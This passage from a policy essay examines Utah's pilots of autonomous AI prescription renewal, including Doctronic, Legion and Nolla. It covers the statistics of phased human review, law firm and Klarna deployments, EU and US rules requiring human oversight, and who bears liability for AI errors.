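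Tuning also weakens the evidence already collected, because the doctors reviewed the more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, uses the term "scope creep" for the wider problem that vendors may substantially change a system without the same scrutiny once an organisation has accepted it. A sensible rule would be to restart full review after any change that makes the system approve more.

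### The licensing board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Its members argued that each refill requires a clinical decision, because somebody has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. They warned that without such decisions, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

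The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to look at the data with them.

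The reply is convincing about the current phase, but the board was also worried about later phases, when prescriptions would reach pharmacies before any doctor had read them. In July, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that the five-member board overseeing the programme was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

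Much of the dispute depends on what the AI should be compared with. The licensing board described how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, while the AI office's memorandum two weeks later said that in practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests and looks only briefly at each patient's recent results. The office acknowledged that precise national data on this are limited. If ordinary renewals are that cursory, Doctronic's long list of questions could be an improvement. A trial could test this by randomly assigning requests to Doctronic or an ordinary clinic and having independent doctors with full records judge both sets of decisions.

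Supporters also point to the harm done when patients don't take their medicines. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. But his examples of that difficulty include patients who cannot afford the drug, and automated renewal does not help them much.

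Most of the gain in access would also remain if a doctor still approved each renewal. Patients can already apply at any hour, in several languages, without an appointment, and a doctor approves the result remotely. Removing that approval would mainly save doctors' time and some waiting. The saving matters to the company because it charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The $8 of a doctor's time assumed in the earlier clinic example is twice that fee.

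The objection had some effect. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Nolla Health, which has a later Utah pilot, met the board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the company's reviews.

### What 250 patients can show

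Under Doctronic's signed agreement, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take, before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes out first and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Published accounts differ from these terms. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

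Suppose the first 250 patients include no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The usual 95% standard takes the highest rate at which that chance is still 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%

The calculation works for other numbers of patients too:

| Patients with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
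|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

In the earlier clinic example, reviewing a renewal was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 0.5%. Showing that the rate is below this would take about 600 patients without an error. On those assumptions, the first phase has too few patients to justify giving up prior review, although both phases together would have enough. If the true rate were 1.2%, about 12 of the 1,000 patients in the second phase would receive a seriously wrong prescription before a doctor saw it.

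These figures assume that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch 70%, finding no serious errors in 250 patients is compatible with a serious error rate of about 1.7%.

The 250 patients also have to cover about 190 drugs, little more than one patient per drug on average, so rare but risky drugs may hardly appear. If one patient in 20 took a blood thinner, the first phase would include only 12 or 13 such patients. Even if 12 were reviewed without a serious error, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 22%. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each drug class, as the press described, would solve much of this. With at least nine classes, that would take at least 2,250 reviews, a manageable number for a company that says it serves tens of thousands of people a day.

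The final phase has a different weakness, which is that a monthly sample leaves most serious errors unread. Suppose Doctronic renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and 50 contain a serious error. A 10% sample would include about five of them and miss the other 45. A 5% sample would include two or three, and in about one month in 13 it would include none.

The sample can still reveal a problem with the system, but slowly. If monthly errors doubled to 100, a 10% sample would contain about ten instead of five. An alarm set to go off at eight errors would miss that doubling in about one month in five, and would go off falsely in about one normal month in eight. Combining several months of samples gives a clearer answer, but patients keep receiving bad renewals in the meantime. A better plan would sample blood thinners and other risky drugs far more heavily than products like vitamin tablets.

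The agreement sets no threshold for moving from one phase to the next. It lists what the company must measure, such as the share of renewals on which the doctor and the AI agree, but the state has promised only that it will not relax review until safety is consistent. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so either it had attracted fewer than 250 patients or the state had continued full review beyond the first 250.

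### Utah's later pilots

A later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines, does include pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company moves to monthly random samples. The system escalates immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

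Doctronic's 91% and 97% results would both fail the 98% test. The comparison is slightly unfair, because even a good doctor may find the standard difficult to meet. In Doctronic's pilot, the second doctor overruled the first on about 6% of the recommended renewals. If two doctors differ that often, a system that made the same decisions as one of them could fail when the other reviewed it. A company might also pass by hiring lenient reviewers. A better test would have independent doctors count serious errors separately from differences of opinion.

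In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. Unlike Doctronic's, Nolla Health's app can start a treatment. It analyses photographs of the patient's face, grades the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients before the prescription goes out, the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month, HealthDay reports. The app may not treat severe acne or prescribe pills, and it excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

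Even if a system treated a hundred patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. That would be alarming for blood thinners but may be acceptable for acne creams, because Nolla's chief executive expects the most likely side effects to be redness, dryness and peeling. Diagnosis is generally harder to automate than a repeat prescription, but a wrong answer does much less damage with acne. Utah could therefore reasonably relax review sooner for Nolla than for Doctronic, even if Nolla's system made more mistakes.

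The other two pilots are August AI, which refills existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which drafts home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes similar phases for both, with licensed professionals checking the output at the start. Both companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This requirement is a useful addition to a patient count because the state can consider how the system performed before letting the company proceed.

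### A law firm and a payments company

Garfield.Law, an English law firm, uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025. The system prepares reminder letters and court documents for claims of up to £10,000. It cannot propose case law, which the regulator considered a high risk for hallucination, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and check only a sample later.

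The ban on case law prevents the kind of errors recorded in Charlotin's database. Most of the letter's remaining content, such as the amount of the debt, the invoice date and the customer's name, comes from the client's own papers. Clients can check these facts even if they cannot check a precedent, so their approval is a real safeguard. They are less likely to notice if the letter overlooks a defence the customer could raise. The authorisation shows that a regulator found the design acceptable, but not how often the system makes such mistakes.

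Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went much further in a less regulated task. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. It compared this to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, while the assistant continued to handle many chats.

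Klarna did not publish how many answers were wrong, so its reversal does not show how often the assistant hallucinated. Customers may have disliked correct answers from a machine, or the assistant may have handled unusual problems badly. But the company reported good results in the first month and took more than a year to acknowledge that quality had fallen. An early success rate is therefore a poor reason to dismantle a human service that the company may need later.

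### What the narrower deployments have in common

The prescription pilots and Garfield.Law have similar designs:

| Deployment | Task | Fixed limits | Planned review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions | About 190 drugs, no dose changes | 250 patients before issue, 1,000 after, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric prescriptions | No new drugs, dose changes or antipsychotics | 250 requests before issue, 1,000 after, then a monthly sample |
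| Nolla | Start treatment for mild or moderate acne | Eight creams and gels | 100 patients before issue, 400 after, then at least 10% a month |
| Garfield.Law | Recover small debts | Claims up to £10,000, no case law | Every output at first, then a sample |

Each system does one narrow job, and its developers or regulators decided in advance what it may not do. These limits apply whether or not an answer is flagged as doubtful, as would a rule that sends every blood-thinner prescription to a doctor. The prescription systems also refer difficult cases to a clinician. Klarna's assistant handled a wider range of requests, so its developers were less able to list the dangerous ones in advance.

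The survival of these projects does not show that this design has made autonomy safe. They have survived partly because people were still checking the work, at least at the start. Companies also announce launches more readily than failures, so similar projects may have failed without anyone reporting it.

Mistakes in most of these tasks can also be reversed if somebody notices in time. A client can correct a letter about a debt, and a patient can stop using a cream. But a patient who bleeds because of an unsuitable blood thinner may suffer permanent harm. The state has proposed limiting the first refill of several blood thinners to 30 days, which would shorten the time an error can continue.

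Doctronic makes errors harder to notice than necessary. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor who first prescribed a drug receives no alert when the AI renews it, and that the company leaves it to patients to tell the doctor. The doctor's software can retrieve the renewal from Surescripts, but the doctor has to look for it. An automatic message would cost very little and would reach the person most likely to know that the patient's kidney test never took place.

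## Who answers for an error that nobody reviewed

If an AI system made a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 prescription renewals, about ten patients would get a seriously wrong prescription over a million renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". It gave safety as a reason, so a very low error rate might persuade some of its members. But those ten patients would still need to know whom to sue or where to complain.

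Responsibility covers three things: who may lawfully act, who pays for harm, and whom a regulator can discipline. In an ordinary clinic, the same doctor is usually responsible in all three ways. A doctor who renews a blood-pressure drug because of a kidney test that never took place still had a licence to prescribe it. A patient harmed by the drug can sue the doctor, whose insurer may pay, and the licensing board can suspend the doctor. When software renews the drug, a state can permit the renewal without settling who pays for harm, and the board has no licence to suspend.

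### Laws that require a person

Some laws require a person to approve an output, while others require only that somebody can step in. The EU has general rules in Article 14 of its AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, its data protection law. Narrower laws cover health insurers in California (SB 1120) and therapy in Illinois.

| Law | Must a person decide first? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
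| AI Act, Article 14 | No, except for some biometric identification | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for decisions with serious effects, but with wide exceptions | In application since May 2018 |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | In effect since January 2025 |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes, for treatment plans | In effect since August 2025 |

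Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many AI medical devices and some tools for judges, but generally not a lawyer's drafting software. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A clinic could probably meet this standard for low-risk prescription renewals without approving each one, if a clinician could monitor the system and reverse its decisions. For riskier drugs, a court might expect closer oversight.

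The article also names automation bias but requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. That is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because people can rely on one another to check, as the several lawyers who handled the brief in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* did.

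None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits. Article 22 might therefore allow a service like Doctronic's to operate in the EU with the patient's explicit consent. It does not cover the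 control of a reactor's temperature, because that is not a decision about a person.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it off. European data protection authorities say that, for the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use, in a separate bill from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties.

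California's law bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. This protects patients from wrongful refusals but does little to protect them from drugs that a system wrongly approves.

In Illinois, AI may not conduct therapy or make independent therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling. Both state laws require something close to full review of the decisions they cover, but neither specifies how long the professional must spend on each one.

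### Utah's waiver

Utah took a different route by agreeing not to enforce some of its rules. The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2024) prohibits practising a licensed profession without a licence. For medicine, this is a third-degree felony, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The ban is still law, but in Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for letting its AI renew prescriptions, provided the company keeps to the terms.

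A doctor's name still appears on each prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this doctor the "prescriber of record" and says "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the division also promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

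On a plain reading, this protects a doctor who lends their name to a renewal without looking at it. A doctor who opens and approves the renewal has done more than lend a name, and so may lose the protection. The difference matters little during full review, because a doctor reads every renewal. Once most renewals reach pharmacies unread, doctors would be safer from discipline if they did not look.

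The state can discipline the company by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary licensing law then applies again. In one respect this is more powerful than disciplining a doctor, because it stops the same fault for every patient at once. But the patient has to rely on the state to do it.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) argued that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. She also compared the pilot to a camel's nose in a tent, suggesting that more would likely follow.

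The state has since responded to some of this. Its FAQ now says companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have malpractice cover or self-insure before enrolling patients. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that in October the state announced a network of outside evaluators and listed "clearer liability provisions" among the improvements in August AI's pilot.

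It is less clear whether the new rules bind Doctronic. The agreement the company signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause and no ban on disclaimers, and the FAQ's list of later changes to that agreement includes neither. The list does include a stricter condition for ending prior review, which now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines rather than 250 in total. The insurance and disclaimer rules may appear in another document.

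Mello's warning about wider use has also partly come true, since Utah authorised Nolla's acne app within nine months of announcing Doctronic's pilot. Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that AI could also prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections before long. Nolla has its own agreement with its own limits, which is better than expanding Doctronic's without public notice. However, the AI office's director can amend Doctronic's procedures in writing after consulting the licensing division, and Doctronic's agreement does not require the medical board's consent.

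### The FDA and proposals to license AI

Utah can waive only its own rules. Holland & Knight point out that the federal prescription requirement and the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over medical devices still apply. The FDA has not reviewed Doctronic's system, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*.

Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, replies that software used this way meets the definition of a medical device in the FDA's guidance. The FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot when he wrote in April. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

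That signal makes the pilot safer for Doctronic in practice, but it leaves open whether the system is a device, and later FDA leaders could take another view. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants Utah to suspend the programme, quotes an earlier warning that the FDA may "look the other way" and leave patients without safety assurances.

Bressman would regulate clinical AI more like a doctor than a device, by licensing it against entry standards and then continuing to monitor it. Device regulation suits a tool with one narrow job, such as reading a CT scan, because testers can measure its performance on a fixed set of tasks. But a single language model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients. Exam questions would not be enough to license one, since a model can do well on them and still invent facts, flatter the patient or give different answers to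 the same case.

His model is American medicine, where the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed how uneven medical schools were and led to common standards. He wants a central authority to set similar standards for AI. He argues that companies will otherwise choose their own benchmarks, persuade a friendly regulator and study the results later. Utah's office disputes part of this because it and the licensing division must approve any benchmark a company proposes.

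Licensing would establish who may act and give a regulator something to suspend, but it fits software less well than it fits doctors. A doctor who passes an exam is the same person the following month, but a vendor can replace a model overnight, so the licence would have to cover a particular version. The threat of losing a career may also make a doctor careful, whereas a threat against software can influence only the people who run the company. Nor would a licence compensate an injured patient unless it came with insurance.

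### Who pays for the harm

A small Canadian case shows how a tribunal can deal with a company that blames its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

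Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

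The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada is persuasive on the narrow point that a company cannot transfer its liability to software, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. His loss was also easy to calculate.

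A patient with kidney damage would have a harder case, because the patient would usually have to prove that somebody fell below the required standard of care and that the unreviewed prescription renewal, not the underlying disease, caused the damage. It is unsettled whether a court would compare the AI with a reasonable doctor or treat it as a defective product. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts "have not worked that out, mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

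The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. However, the directive covers injury and damage to property, so it would not help a client who lost a lawsuit because of a false citation.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This makes an injured patient more likely to receive money. But the policy is a contract between the company and its insurer, so it does not oblige a court to apply that standard. The policy's value to a patient depends on its limits and exclusions.

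Insurers also have a reason to examine the evidence. A run of 1,250 patients without a serious error could not rule out an error rate of 0.24%. If each error cost $2,000, as in the earlier clinic example, errors at that rate would cost an average of $4.80 per renewal, more than Doctronic's $4 fee.

How much of the harm a company expects to pay for also affects how much review it will buy. In that example, an $8 review paid for itself above an error rate of 0.5%, provided the clinic bore the whole $2,000. If it bears only a share of the cost, then

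error rate at which review pays = 8 / (2,000 × 0.8 × share of the cost)

If the company bears half the cost of an error, the error rate above which review saves it money rises to 1%. If it bears a tenth, the threshold rises to 5%, and the company would save money by leaving a 4% error rate unreviewed. Patients would bear most of the remaining cost. A disclaimer that holds up in court can therefore reduce safety even if the software stays the same.

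### Reviewers who absorb the blame

Requiring a human signature can make this problem worse. A doctor whose company expects 40 approvals in 10 minutes has 15 seconds for each. If a patient is harmed, the company can point to the doctor's approval, although the company set the pace. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

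ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report, and the software was not a language model. Still, the case shows that when a rule requires a doctor to make a decision, the doctor can sign it with almost no review.

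Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

Defenders of named reviewers reply that without them, nobody would have a personal reason to object. *Better together*, a study of the EU's AI Act, identifies this as one of the main arguments for human oversight, which assigns responsibility to people where AI systems have no legal liability. A doctor who could lose their licence has a reason to refuse the forty renewals, and a recorded refusal makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance later. If enough doctors refuse, the company has to slow down or improve the software.

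Making the signer personally responsible works only if they can realistically refuse to sign. A doctor who needs the job may sign anyway, and a company can look for a less demanding doctor. Personal responsibility also did not stop hundreds of lawyers from filing false citations in court, although it may have made others more careful.

Responsibility should be divided according to who controls what. The company decides how many outputs each reviewer gets, so it should pay for harm whether or not somebody signed off on the output. Reviewers should face discipline if they had the time and authority to check but didn't. Article 26 of the AI Act moves in this direction by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

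Regulators would need records to apply such a rule. Suppose an audit finds that 1% of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer has approved 5,000 in a row without changing any. About 50 errors have probably gone through. The company is mainly at fault if the log shows 15 seconds per output, but the reviewer has more to explain if it shows ten minutes.

### What would settle the open points

The most informative court case would involve a patient harmed by a prescription renewal that no doctor had read. The court would have to decide whether to hold the company to a doctor's standard or treat it as the maker of a product. It might also have to decide whether a disclaimer was valid and whether the named prescriber owed the patient a duty of care. A ruling could take years, and a company with a weak defence would have good reason to settle first.

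Utah's legislature could act sooner by making the company liable for its AI's mistakes, as an employer is for a doctor's, and by requiring insurance. The AI office must report to legislators every year before 30 November and recommend any changes in the law. A simpler fix, which needs no new statute, would be for the parties to delete the clause that protects a doctor who only lends a name.

Federal law determines whether an AI may prescribe at all. In April, Bressman described a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, but it had not left committee. If it passed, it would settle who may prescribe but could still leave open who pays for an error. If the FDA formally decided that Doctronic's system is a device, the company might need the agency's authorisation before it could continue.

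In Europe, no court can apply the high-risk duties in Article 14 of the AI Act before December 2027. A ruling under the GDPR could come earlier, and the most useful one would decide whether a decision still counts as solely automated if a clinician approves it in 15 seconds.
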